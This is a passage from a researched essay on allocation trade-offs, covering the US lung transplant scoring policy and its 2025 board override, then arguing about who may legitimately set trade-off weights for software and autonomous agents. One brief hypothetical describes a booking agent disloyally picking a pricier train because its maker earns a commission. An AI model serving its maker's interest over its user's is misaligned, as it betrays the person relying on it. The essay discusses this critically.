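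score = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles − 1.601 if the candidate is under 12 ± 1.008 for blood type

The last term is positive if the candidate's blood type is identical to the donor's and negative if it is only compatible. Dividing the coefficients shows that being 143 miles closer counted as much as 25 extra points of medical priority, so a candidate with a score of 45 would outrank one with a score of 70 who was 150 miles further away.

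Rankings from this formula had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. But no weighted sum can reproduce the circles, because distance did not matter within a circle and outweighed everything else across a boundary. Nobody chose the rate of 143 miles, which is an average of these two extremes. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not match what policymakers intended.

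In OPTN's later comparison of the old rules with other weightings, distance had 81% of the total weight. That figure means little without the range of distances used to calculate it. The calculation compares a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 miles away, which is further than lungs can realistically travel. With the same coefficients and a range of 1,000 miles, distance would get 48%, and with a range below about 550 miles, medical priority would count for more than distance.

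### Asking 196 people

From August to early October 2020, OPTN invited anyone interested to compare the attributes two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part. Of these, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their family members.

When OPTN gave six groups of participants equal influence, access for people under 18 came first with 22% of the weight, and placement efficiency came last with 10%. The groups disagreed about much of the rest. Only the hospital professionals put medical urgency first. People who work for the organisations that recover organs put prior living donors first, which every other group ranked last or second to last. But every group wanted survival after transplant to count for more than it did in the old lung allocation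 score, which gave it half as much weight as urgency.

These answers are weak evidence of what the public wants, and Alcorn warned the committee not to treat them as an opinion survey. The participants volunteered. Most of those in the patient category had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so people still waiting, who had the most at stake, were a minority even there. Counting the groups equally stopped the hospital professionals from dominating, but it gave two-thirds of the influence to the four smallest groups, which contained a quarter of the participants.

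Another problem was that the questions asked how important each attribute should be, not how much a particular improvement was worth. People who finished the 16 comparisons in one session took eight minutes on average, or half a minute per comparison. One participant gave medical urgency the highest possible rating over survival after transplant, while admitting, "I don't exactly understand the priority to survive the 1st year."

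### Ten thousand weightings

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS tried to show the committee what different weights would do. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in the working paper *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe the method:

1. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random.
2. They ran each set 20 times through a simulator that replays the allocation of 3,326 donated lungs to 6,546 candidates between 2009 and 2011. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data under a federal contract, had built it.
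3. They fitted simple formulas that predict 47 outcomes from the weights, including deaths, distances and differences between groups of patients. On simulations held back for testing, the formulas explained between 85% and 99% of the variation.
4. They applied the ε-constraint method to these formulas, looking for the fewest deaths on the waiting list under a series of limits on the median distance.

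Quick formulas replaced slow simulations, so committee members could start with the outcomes they wanted instead of with weights. In an example in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023), a user asks for the fewest deaths with a median distance of at most 200 miles and no drop in the transplant rate for young children. Within seconds, the program returns a set of weights and predicts 932 deaths instead of 1,077.

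The old policy turned out to be well inside the frontier. Some weightings kept the same median distance and had far fewer deaths, so on those two objectives the old circles were in the same position as the county's plan E. Along the frontier, lowering the weight on placement efficiency saved lives but sent lungs further. The gains became much smaller below a weight of about 10%, where the median distance was about 175 miles. At that point the simulator predicted about 118 fewer deaths over two years than under the old policy, a fall of roughly 20%. (The 2023 paper gives more than 100 a year, which is about twice as many.)

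For people under 18, the team instead examined how low the transplant rate could fall at each weight, whatever the other weights were. A weight of 10% was enough to match the old policy, and going beyond 15–20% added little. An informal UNOS analysis had earlier suggested 30%.

### From the analysts to the board

The team presented its results to the committee in March 2021. SRTR then ran its own simulations with patients from 2018 and 2019 and predicted an even larger fall in deaths, of about 40%. The committee sent a proposal out for public comment in August and confirmed it in October. The decision belonged to OPTN's board, which approved the proposal in December. The policy took effect on 9 March 2023.

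The policy's weights, as given in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, can be set beside the earlier evidence (all figures are percentages):

| Attribute | Old rules, inferred | Public exercise | Committee's answers to the same exercise | Policy from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
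| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | – | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(The committee's 19% for biology follows from Alcorn's statement that its answers gave 54% to equity and 46% to utility. The old rules' figure for age reflects a preference for adults when the donor was an adult.)

Under these weights, going from the worst to the best placement efficiency counts 40% as much as going from the least to the most urgent medical condition. Being under 18 counts 80% as much as that change in urgency.

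A higher weight on placement efficiency would have shortened journeys, but the committee accepted longer ones in return for fewer deaths. It also accepted a loss for patients aged 65 or over, whose transplant rate SRTR's simulations predicted would fall. The simulations predicted that rates would rise considerably for children and teenagers and modestly for adults under 50. Because one group was expected to lose, the new policy was not an improvement in Pareto's original sense, even though it did better than the old one on total deaths.

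### How far the analysts steered the committee

The analysts singled out a weight of 10% for placement efficiency and 15–20% for people under 18, and the committee chose 10% and 20%. Papalexopoulos and colleagues state that the committee adopted their recommendations. An earlier study of liver allocation, published in 2020, also presented trade-off curves but left the choice of a point to policymakers. By singling out specific weights, the lung analysts came much closer to making the choice themselves.

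They marked 10% because the curve bends there, and it bent in about the same place when they replaced distance with cost or with the share of lungs that travel by air. But as with any knee point, someone who thinks that preventing a few more deaths is worth many more flights should still want a weight below 10%.

SRTR's check was also weaker than it sounds, because its final round of simulations compared only weights of 10%, 15% and 20%. Those simulations can show that deaths rise when the weight goes above 10%, but not that a weight below 10% would save few lives.

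Before drawing the curve, the analysts fixed the weight for people under 18 at 20%, gave urgency and survival after transplant equal weight at the committee's request, and ruled out policies that widened the gaps between blood types or between tall and short candidates. They also focused on deaths on the waiting list, partly because survival after a transplant is harder to predict. As a result, the curve is little help in judging whether survival after transplant deserved a quarter of the score.

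The same few people also worked on most of the evidence. James Alcorn of UNOS wrote the report on the public exercise and co-wrote both the analysis of the old rules and the MIT team's papers. This overlap made it less likely that someone with a different view would frame the options, though there is nothing sinister about it.

Still, the committee did more than approve what it was shown. In 2020, its own answers gave survival after transplant a weight of only 10%, well below urgency, but it eventually gave the two equal weight, much as the public exercise had. The final weights differed from the committee's first opinion, though this doesn't prove that the public changed the committee's mind. Anyone could see the weights and object before they took effect.

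### What happened after March 2023

The early results were good. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* compares the first year with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 for every 100 patient-years of waiting, and removals from the list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17. That 29% fall is between the MIT team's prediction of 20% and SRTR's prediction of 40%.

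A comparison of two years can't show that the score caused all of this. SRTR's national report for 2024 describes a large increase in available donors, which would have helped under any rules. However, after 18 months OPTN found that survival six months after a transplant was unchanged, so the extra transplants hadn't obviously worsened results.

Women gained more than men. In a study of 6,878 candidates, described in HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men*, women's adjusted transplant rate was 0.68 times men's before the change and 0.84 times men's after it.

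The committee used the MIT team's analysis to help justify giving blood type a low weight of 5%, because a high weight would favour type O candidates at the expense of everyone else. OPTN later had to correct how the score treats blood type. Transplant rates for type O candidates then rose, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. In mid-October 2025, the committee was still looking for ways to improve type O candidates' access (OPTN, 2025).

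### The board overrules its committee

By the end of that month the committee had a different task. The staff who place organs sometimes skip candidates, for example because working through a long list would take too long. About 15% of lungs were placed out of sequence in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that supervises OPTN, had found that this happened more often after the new score took effect. OPTN's board wanted a remedy, and the obvious one was to give placement efficiency more weight, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top of each list.

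The 2021 frontier did not cover this problem. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had warned that the simulator does not account for how clinicians change their behavior when the rules change. A score that is on the frontier in a simulation can do worse in practice if people don't follow it.

On 17 November 2025, the committee considered three new scales for converting distance into points, each with its own weight (OPTN, 2025). One option combined a weight of 15% with a scale that gave far fewer points beyond 400 miles. In simulations, it shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and reduced the typical number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

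The bend in the curve had also moved. Deaths stayed roughly stable up to a weight of 18% with one of the new scales, but were already rising at 10% with another. The 10% weight that looked like a natural stopping point in 2021 therefore depended on the scale and the data behind it.

All twelve members who voted wanted no change until there was more evidence. Skipping had already become less common without any change to the score. Members also worried about children and about short candidates, who are often women and already wait longer. One pointed out that hospitals get a fixed time to answer each offer, so going through the first 20 places on the list could take 11 hours no matter how close together the hospitals were. The committee then voted on which option it would choose if it had to. Nine members picked the 15% option and three abstained.

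Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025). Board members had reasonably asked whether the recent improvement would last once people felt less closely watched. The agency's representative had also told the committee that OPTN faced growing legal costs. The other weights fell in proportion. Urgency and survival after transplant each went from 25% to 23.6%, and the weight for people under 18 went from 20% to 18.9%. The full range of placement efficiency is now worth 64% as much as the full range of urgency, up from 40%.

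Public comment came only after the change took effect in May 2026. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the board ignored a unanimous committee, acted without prior consultation and put high-risk patients in danger. The complaint about consultation is hard to answer, especially because skipping was already declining. The complaint about the committee is accurate but omits its second vote, which the board largely followed. The board also saw simulations, contrary to some commenters' claim that it saw no data, but the committee had produced them in a hurry and they showed possible harm to short candidates.

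The comment period closed on 3 July 2026. By one count, nearly 350 people had used the Lung Transplant Foundation's online tool, which provides a template letter, so the comments, like the 196 answers of 2020, are not a representative sample. Under the board's resolution, the change expires 12 months after it took effect unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

The resolution applies to every OPTN policy that gives points for placement efficiency. The MIT team had begun similar work on kidneys, livers, hearts and pancreases, but the project had stalled. At the November meeting the board discussed "unpausing" it, so those organs still had no score of this kind at the start of 2026.

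## The argument for an accountable decision-maker

Anyone who dislikes the weights in the American lung score can find out which board approved them and complain to it. There is a general argument that every trade-off of this kind needs a person or body who can be held to account for it, even when a computer does most of the work. Most of the argument's six steps survive criticism, but they don't show that a human has to make every decision.

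### Cause, responsibility, authority and accountability

Suppose a program picks plan B, the county builds it, and a farmer dies after waiting 50 minutes for an ambulance that would have taken 20 minutes under plan D. His family could ask four questions:

- What **caused** the death? The choice of B did, along with his illness and perhaps snow on the road.
- Who is **responsible** for it, in the sense of deserving blame? This usually takes some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it.
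- Who had the **authority** to choose B, meaning the right to decide?
- Who is **accountable** for the choice, meaning obliged to give the family reasons, to face their challenge, and to accept correction or a penalty if it was a bad one?

Causing an outcome, deserving blame for it, having authority over it and having to answer for it are different things. Snow can cause a delay but can't deserve blame. An analyst who secretly changes a weight is responsible for the result but had no authority to make the change. The council's leader may have to resign over what the analyst did, despite doing nothing wrong. An absolute monarch would have the legal authority to site the stations but answer to nobody.

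Authority also has limits. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) says that it applies to certain people and within a certain scope, and that in law it always depends on a rule that confers the power. For example, the county's medical director may have authority over which drugs the ambulances carry but not over where they wait.

"Legitimate" has a less settled meaning. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, uses it for power that stays within the proper constraints, and treats the right to hold that power as a separate matter. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use it mainly for who may hold power, rather than how they use it and for what ends. In the argument below, power is legitimate if the right people hold it and use it in the right way.

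### The six steps

1. Dominance does not select among the options that remain after it has eliminated the others.
2. Whatever does select among them adds a ranking of gains and losses.
3. Where the gains and losses fall on different people, imposing the ranking is a form of power over them.
4. Such power is legitimate only if the community has authorised it, whoever holds it can explain its use, and people can challenge it.
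5. An autonomous agent, meaning software that acts without step-by-step instructions, does not meet these conditions by itself.
6. So a person or body that does meet them must make the trade-off or adopt it.

The first step follows from the definition of dominance, and A, B, C and D illustrate it. The conclusion is conditional, since it covers only what the county needs to choose legitimately, not whether anyone suitable exists. The county can't avoid choosing by doing nothing, because keeping the present stations also favours some residents over others.

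### Could the weights be facts?

Drawing lots between B and D still requires someone to choose which plans go into the draw and what chance each one gets, even though it may seem to add no ranking.

A more serious doubt is whether the chooser adds the ranking or discovers it. There may be a correct rate for trading lives against rural coverage, which a careful enough person or machine could find. Picking B would then be more like diagnosing an illness than making a law. The choice would still depend on a view about how much coverage a life is worth, so that step of the argument holds. But the view could be true, and a person or machine that knows the correct rate has a better claim to decide than one that only has a preference.

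It is hard to show that anyone has found the right rate. If the medical director forecasts that B will save 90 lives a year, the county can build B and count the lives saved. No similar test would show that 1.9 points per life was right and 0.7 was wrong.

Perhaps the ranking already exists in people's preferences, and a system only has to collect it. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, propose something close to this for government regulation. A separate AI agent would learn each stakeholder group's preferences, and the system would combine them by an explicit rule. Their example is where to put several polluting power plants. Under majority rule, the other voters can put all the plants in one neighbourhood. If votes are weighted by the harm each voter would suffer, that neighbourhood may be able to prevent this.

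The same thing happens when the county chooses between A and D. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents live in the town and want A, while 30 live in the countryside and want D. A majority vote selects A. If each rural resident has three times as much at stake and the rule weights votes by stake, D wins by 90 to 70. The residents' preferences don't determine a ranking of the plans until someone picks the rule.

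Hofweber and colleagues accept this. They want the rule to be public because it expresses the values that a decision aims at, and their system would only make recommendations. A regulator would decide, and might have to publicly justify any departure from the recommendation. Their proposal therefore fits the conclusion of the six-step argument fairly well. They leave open who picks the rule and who divides the public into groups, and nobody has built the system. They are confident that its recommendations would be easy to explain, which seems optimistic, because a model of what rural residents want could be wrong in ways that are hard to see from outside.

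### When a trade-off is nobody else's business

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who can't do the same in return. The council has this kind of power over the valley's residents, who can't move the council's ambulances.

A traveller who asks a software agent to book a train is in a different position. If the agent books the expensive fast train because its maker earns a commission, the traveller can complain that it was disloyal. But the traveller plainly has the right to prefer a cheap ticket to a spare hour. Lazar accepts an exception for choices that are rightly one person's to make, and Stone and Mittelstadt remark that a girl can choose her own birthday dinner whatever her brother wants. The argument therefore doesn't apply to many of the trade-offs that people might hand to software.

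Still, many small choices can add up to power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The chief executive of the company that made it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts. The company behind a popular booking agent might likewise end up influencing which trains the railway runs.

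Such a company could reply that its users agreed to its terms. Lazar thinks this settles little if the effects reach people who never agreed, or if refusing isn't a reasonable option.

Not every use of software creates a new power. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that people who already hold power legitimately, such as employers hiring within the law, need no new authorisation. They think a new power relationship arises when automation brings in a new party or changes the kind of decision. On this view, the council can put its own weights in a spreadsheet without asking anyone, but if it buys a program whose supplier chose the weights, the supplier gains a power over the valley that nobody gave it. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues more generally that only those with the authority to exercise power within an institution should do so.

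### Authority for whoever decides best

The requirement that a community authorise power has a well-known rival, Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer rests on two main conditions:

- People would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by following their own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
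- The matter is one where conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This is the independence condition.

A pharmacist's instructions about a dose meet both conditions. Instructions about whom to marry would fail the independence condition even if they were excellent. Neither condition requires votes or explanations, so a system that reliably chose better than the council might have a claim to authority even if nobody had elected or understood it.

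One response is that this confuses an expert with a boss, a mistake the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of someone who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does but isn't entitled to take over. This example is less damaging to Raz than it looks, because managing one's own money is plausibly something it matters to do oneself, so the independence condition may already rule out the takeover.

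The ambulance plans are a harder case for Raz because his test assumes that one can follow reasons more or less well. A machine might easily do better than the council at forecasting lives saved or detecting that C dominates E. But if no ranking of B and D is correct, no one can follow reasons better than anyone else in choosing between them. Everyone does have a reason to want the matter settled, as Raz could answer, but the council, a coin or a machine could each settle it, and his test gives no basis for choosing among them.

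The service conception therefore threatens the argument only if there is a correct trade-off rate, a machine can find it more reliably than people can, and residents have some way of knowing this. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* interprets Raz as limiting his view to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance, which becomes difficult if a system is far more capable than they are. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects more broadly that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

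### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar thinks that power needs authorisation even when its holder is wise, because power puts some people above others. A community restores some equality by deciding who holds power, setting limits on it and keeping the ability to remove those who hold it. He derives a publicity requirement from this: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether power is being used legitimately and with proper authority.

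He asks the reader to imagine a state that does only good things, but whose citizens can't find out whether it follows its own rules or who gave it the right to act. Calling such a state legitimate seems close to a contradiction. Citizens can't hold officials to account if they can't see whether those officials break the rules. Authorisation also resembles consent, which counts for little if it is uninformed and which people must be able to withdraw.

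In another of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, tells each of them privately, and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter that the passer-by didn't drop. The town meant to give its constables authority, but none of them can show that they have it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give it to them.

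Lazar also claims that people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals don't have equal standing. This is a stronger claim than he needs. A secretive council might treat the valley's residents fairly, but they would have no way to check, or to insist on fair treatment if it stopped.

He argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the community as a whole, not only to the person a decision affects. Explaining how a system works, rather than every result, is usually enough, and where secrecy matters, as in the armed forces, the explanation can go to elected representatives. In the county, a good explanation would cover the rule the program applied, the data it used, and whether slightly different data would have produced a different plan. It would also include an audit trail from the decision back through everyone who authorised it, ending with the public.

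An obvious objection is that people often prefer results to explanations. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because trials can show that the treatment works, doctors and patients want the same thing, and patients have good grounds for trusting a well-run health system.

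This reply also suggests that the county could accept an unexplained forecast much more easily than an unexplained weight. A program that forecasts lives saved can be somewhat opaque, because the council can compare its forecasts with what happens. The council can't build trust this way in a program that sets how many points of coverage a life is worth, because there is no outcome to compare that value with.

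People are not very transparent either, and they often invent reasons after the fact. Lazar answers that institutions can explain their decisions without access to anyone's private thoughts, by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the power to decide. He also treats the requirement as a matter of degree, and accepts that an important enough goal can justify power that doesn't meet it. A paramedic who commandeers a helicopter during a flood still owes an explanation later.

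### Consent, shared reasons and votes

Even if power needs authorisation, it isn't obvious what would count as authorising an automated decision. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three standard theories of what makes a state legitimate and find that they fit such decisions badly.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary. People often don't know that a system is making decisions about them, and few could understand the system if they did. They may also have no alternative. Someone having a heart attack in the valley can't choose a different ambulance service. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work for low-stakes services that people can easily do without.

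**Public reason**, a theory associated with John Rawls, requires officials to justify power by reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. Rawls intended it for constitutional basics, and it does not settle more detailed questions. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a court should be willing to detain to hold one additional dangerous defendant. In the county, everyone can accept that lives matter and that rural residents count as much as townspeople, but these reasons do not rule out A, B, C or D.

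**Democratic authorisation** gives each citizen equal influence over who holds power and on what terms. Stone and Mittelstadt cautiously favour it, mainly because it can cope with disagreements that are never resolved. They answer the objection that voters can't judge technical questions by arguing that voters don't have to. Legislatures, for example, set the rules for insurance companies and let the companies set the premiums. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that an imperfect process can still confer some legitimacy.

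They also complain that much of the writing on automated decisions discusses whether systems are accurate, efficient or fair, which doesn't settle who should have the power. Popularity doesn't settle it either, since the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their frauds came to light. That is a reason to be careful with *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which takes a sociological approach, examining what makes people *recognise* power as legitimate. Its warning that automation can lead to "governance by no one" is still apt, but a county could make residents feel that someone was in charge when no one was.

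The insurance analogy is incomplete, though, because a law may not settle the trade-off. A law that told the county to "balance" lives against rural coverage would permit every plan from A to D. The more of the trade-off the law leaves open, the more the outcome depends on whoever makes the choice.

De Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, tries to fill this gap with a procedure for public bodies that are choosing AI systems. Officials first narrow the list using dominance, Sen's rule and a similar test for vague terms such as "transparency". When the remaining systems set fundamental values against each other, the officials hold a structured discussion and then a vote, under six conditions:

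1. They publish the decision and the reasons for it.
2. They rely on reasons and evidence that all sides can accept as relevant.
3. They include the people affected, especially groups that such processes usually leave out.
4. They cooperate on fair terms and help participants who are new to this kind of debate.
5. They let people appeal, and revise the decision when new evidence warrants it.
6. They give some body the power to enforce the other conditions.

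The list is useful because it turns "authorised, explained and open to challenge" into things an inspector could look for. But it doesn't specify a voting rule, and in the county a majority vote and a vote weighted by harm led to different plans.

De Fine Licht applies the procedure to the Swedish Public Employment Service, which uses a neural network to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The program sorts them into people who need little help, people who suit a particular support scheme, and people who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the final decision, but they have instructions to follow the program in most cases and little freedom to overrule it. Because caseworkers didn't decide where to divide the groups, they can't tell a jobseeker much about the reasons for those divisions.

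### What a machine lacks

An AI agent could give reasons on request, and its owner could let people appeal, but it can't authorise itself. Neither can a councillor. Councillors get their authority from election law, and minutes, courts and voters make them accountable. An agent can therefore be very good at its job and still not meet the conditions *by itself*, because skill doesn't confer authority, and institutions have to supply what is missing.

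A legislature could try to make a program accountable by naming it in law and giving residents a right to appeal its decisions. But residents would then hold to account the body that hears the appeals and can change the program's weights, rather than the program itself.

American constitutional law offers a test of how much a legislature may hand over. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the *non-delegation doctrine*, Congress can let an agency make rules only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that agencies could use machine learning even to make rules without breaching this doctrine:

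1. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, which is a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise.
2. Courts have accepted "the public interest" as an intelligible principle, so a precise, measurable goal must be acceptable too.
3. Courts dislike delegation to private parties because those parties have interests of their own. An algorithm has none, and pursues whatever goal officials specify.
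4. Officials stay in control, because they define the possible rules and can reject a result, change the system or switch it off.
5. The algorithm therefore serves as a measuring instrument, and agencies have always been free to use those.

Coglianese and Lehr cite a case in which the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio audiences. The court allowed this because the commission still decided which combinations of stations served the public interest. They compare machine learning to a thermometer that food-safety officials use when deciding how cold to keep fish.

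If the council decides that a life is worth 1.9 points of coverage and a program then finds that B scores highest, this analysis seems right, because the council has made the trade-off and the program has only done the arithmetic. But the constitutional test is very easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down laws under the doctrine only a couple of times, all during the New Deal, and Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that legality is only one standard for judging such systems. The thermometer comparison is also incomplete, because someone who knows how warm the fish is must still decide how much spoilage to accept to save on refrigeration.

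### Policy in the purchase order

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) shows that officials often buy a finished product without specifying the objective, which leaves the choices to the supplier. It cites a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for information about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve or how to measure its success.

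When a defendant challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS in sentencing, the case reached the state's supreme court without any court establishing how the program used gender. Such programs also tend to predict arrests rather than crimes, because nobody has complete data on crimes. Since police have historically watched some communities more closely than others, using arrests as a stand-in for reoffending is a decision about whom to treat as dangerous.

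In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocers serving Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps, after a program flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars as probable fraud. A reporter found innocent explanations. The women who shopped there often came in groups, bought a month's halal meat at once, and ordered it by price instead of by weight. Someone had decided to use one model of normal shopping for the whole country, and Mulligan and Bamberger count this as a policy decision.

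They blame what they call a procurement mindset. American law requires agencies to explain many policies publicly and consult on them, but it largely exempts contracts, so a policy built into a purchased product can take effect without either step. They want agencies to treat the design of such systems as policymaking, with expert deliberation, public participation, and software that shows which settings involve value judgments so that people can dispute them.

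Coglianese and Lehr described how an agency could keep control of a trade-off, and these findings don't refute that. But the findings undermine the assurance that humans *must* have specified the goal, at least if "humans" means authorised officials. When a supplier specifies it, the courts' concern about private interests applies again.

### Systems without a stated objective

Coglianese and Lehr wrote about systems whose objective someone had put into numbers. A modern language model can work from a one-sentence request. Suppose an official gives a model the table of plans and asks it to recommend the best one for the county, and it recommends B. Its developers trained it using objective functions, for example to make it predict text and give answers that people rated highly, but none of those functions concerned ambulances. The model may not have used a consistent rate to trade lives against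 coverage. If it did, no official chose that rate and no document records it.

The delegation might still be constitutional, since "the best plan for the county" is hardly vaguer than "the public interest". But the argument that the technology forces humans to make the trade-off in advance no longer works. Comparing the model to a measuring instrument also works poorly, because the official has asked it what to do.

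Asking the model for its reasons is only a partial remedy. Hofweber and colleagues point out that it would remain unclear whether the stated reasons had determined the answer or came afterwards. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar finds it very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet a publicity requirement. The council could instead put hundreds of invented plans to the model and infer a trade-off rate from its answers, much as analysts inferred weights from the old lung rules. If the answers were consistent, the council could debate the rate and adopt or reject it, but the council would then be supplying the objective itself.

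The law has also changed since 2017, when Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to be lenient with an agency that adopted machine learning without explicit permission from Congress. They expected this partly because courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, as Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* The Court also requires Congress to be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance.

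Caputo nevertheless thinks that administrative law is a good model for delegating to AI, because legislatures have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. Agencies get limited tasks, must give their true reasons, and must consult the public, so a court can check the process without mastering the subject. In Caputo's example, an AI system does the technical work of proposing a threshold for when a developer must run safety evaluations, but an accountable human may still have to decide whether to accept it.

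### If nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a **responsibility gap**. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could control or predict it. A learning system changes with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do. The machine isn't a suitable object of blame either, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

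One reply is that people can be at fault for using a machine they can't predict, just as someone can be at fault for letting a strange dog loose in a playground. This narrows the gap but doesn't always close it, because the decision to use the machine may have been sensible.

The gap also concerns blame, and a body can be accountable without being to blame. A legislature can decide in advance that the council must answer for whatever its ambulance software does, compensate people it harms and correct the system. Imprisoning a councillor for an accident nobody could foresee would be unjust, but making the council explain it or voting the councillor out would not. The losses from a trade-off are usually foreseeable anyway. The council can't know which farmer will die under B, but it knows that B leaves half the rural population more than 30 minutes from an ambulance.

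John Danaher drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2022, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Many choices are *tragic*, meaning that every option leaves some serious moral claim unmet. In Danaher's account, people cope by persuading themselves that nothing was really lost, by choosing and living with the guilt, or by passing the choice to someone else. All of these have drawbacks, and passing the choice on normally just moves the guilt to another person. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it could have fewer drawbacks for everyone. But this helps only if people stop looking for a human to blame afterwards.

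This idea is humane and has some force when a choice torments the person who has to make it, such as an exhausted doctor with one ventilator and two patients. For public decisions, most of the benefit is available without a responsibility gap. If a hospital board adopts a rule for allocating ventilators and a program applies it, the doctor is spared the choice, but the board still has to explain the rule to the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator.

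The board now carries the burden, as Danaher might point out, but its members share it and decide calmly, with time and advice. Their discomfort may also be useful, because people who dislike both B and D have a motive to look for a sixth plan. A responsibility gap would relieve the decision-makers but would not help the people who lose out, who would still wait for the ambulance and have nobody to complain to.

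### Making a trade-off or adopting it

The argument allows an accountable body to adopt a trade-off that it didn't devise. For its approval to be more than a formality, the body needs to know what the trade-off is, for example how many points of coverage it would give up to save a life. It also needs the authority to set that rate and the ability to change it when residents raise good objections.

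Suppose two counties use the same software to move ambulances between stations throughout the day. In the first, the council has debated and published the rate at which the program trades lives against rural coverage, reviews it every year, and hears complaints, but nobody approves individual moves. In the second, an official approves every move by clicking a button, but the supplier chose the rate and the official has never seen it. A valley resident who has waited too long for an ambulance can get a proper answer only in the first county, even though a person approves every move in the second.

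## Delegating trade-offs to autonomous agents

A council can answer for software that moves ambulances all day if the council sets the rate at which the software trades one goal for another and can change that rate. But in many existing systems, engineers tune the weights that determine this rate, or the weights emerge from training. Having a person approve the results is often a weak substitute for setting the rate.

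### Four things a council can hand over

| What the council hands over | Example | Who can answer for the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | A program picks one of the five plans, and the council votes on whether to build it | The council, which sees the choice before anything happens |
| Applying fixed weights | The council values a life at 1.9 points of coverage, and the software moves ambulances accordingly | The council for the rate, and the operator for applying it correctly |
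| Setting the weights | The supplier or the software chooses the rate | The supplier, if anyone can reach it; the council only for buying the software, unless it learns the rate and adopts it |
| Revising the weights | The software adjusts its rate as it learns from new calls | Whoever can limit, stop or reverse the adjustments |

The delegations in the table don't become steadily more dangerous from top to bottom. Choosing one plan for the whole county settles a bigger trade-off than a week of ambulance moves, but it happens once and the council can reject it. An agent applying a fixed rate may make thousands of decisions a day, but none of them needs a new judgement about what a life is worth. In the last two rows, the agent makes that judgement too.

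It isn't always obvious who set a weight. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photos and got false matches, 40% of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for that task. A lower threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer real ones, so the threshold acts as a trade-off rate between the two errors. If a police force got false matches with the same setting, Amazon could blame the force for choosing it, and the force could blame Amazon for allowing it.

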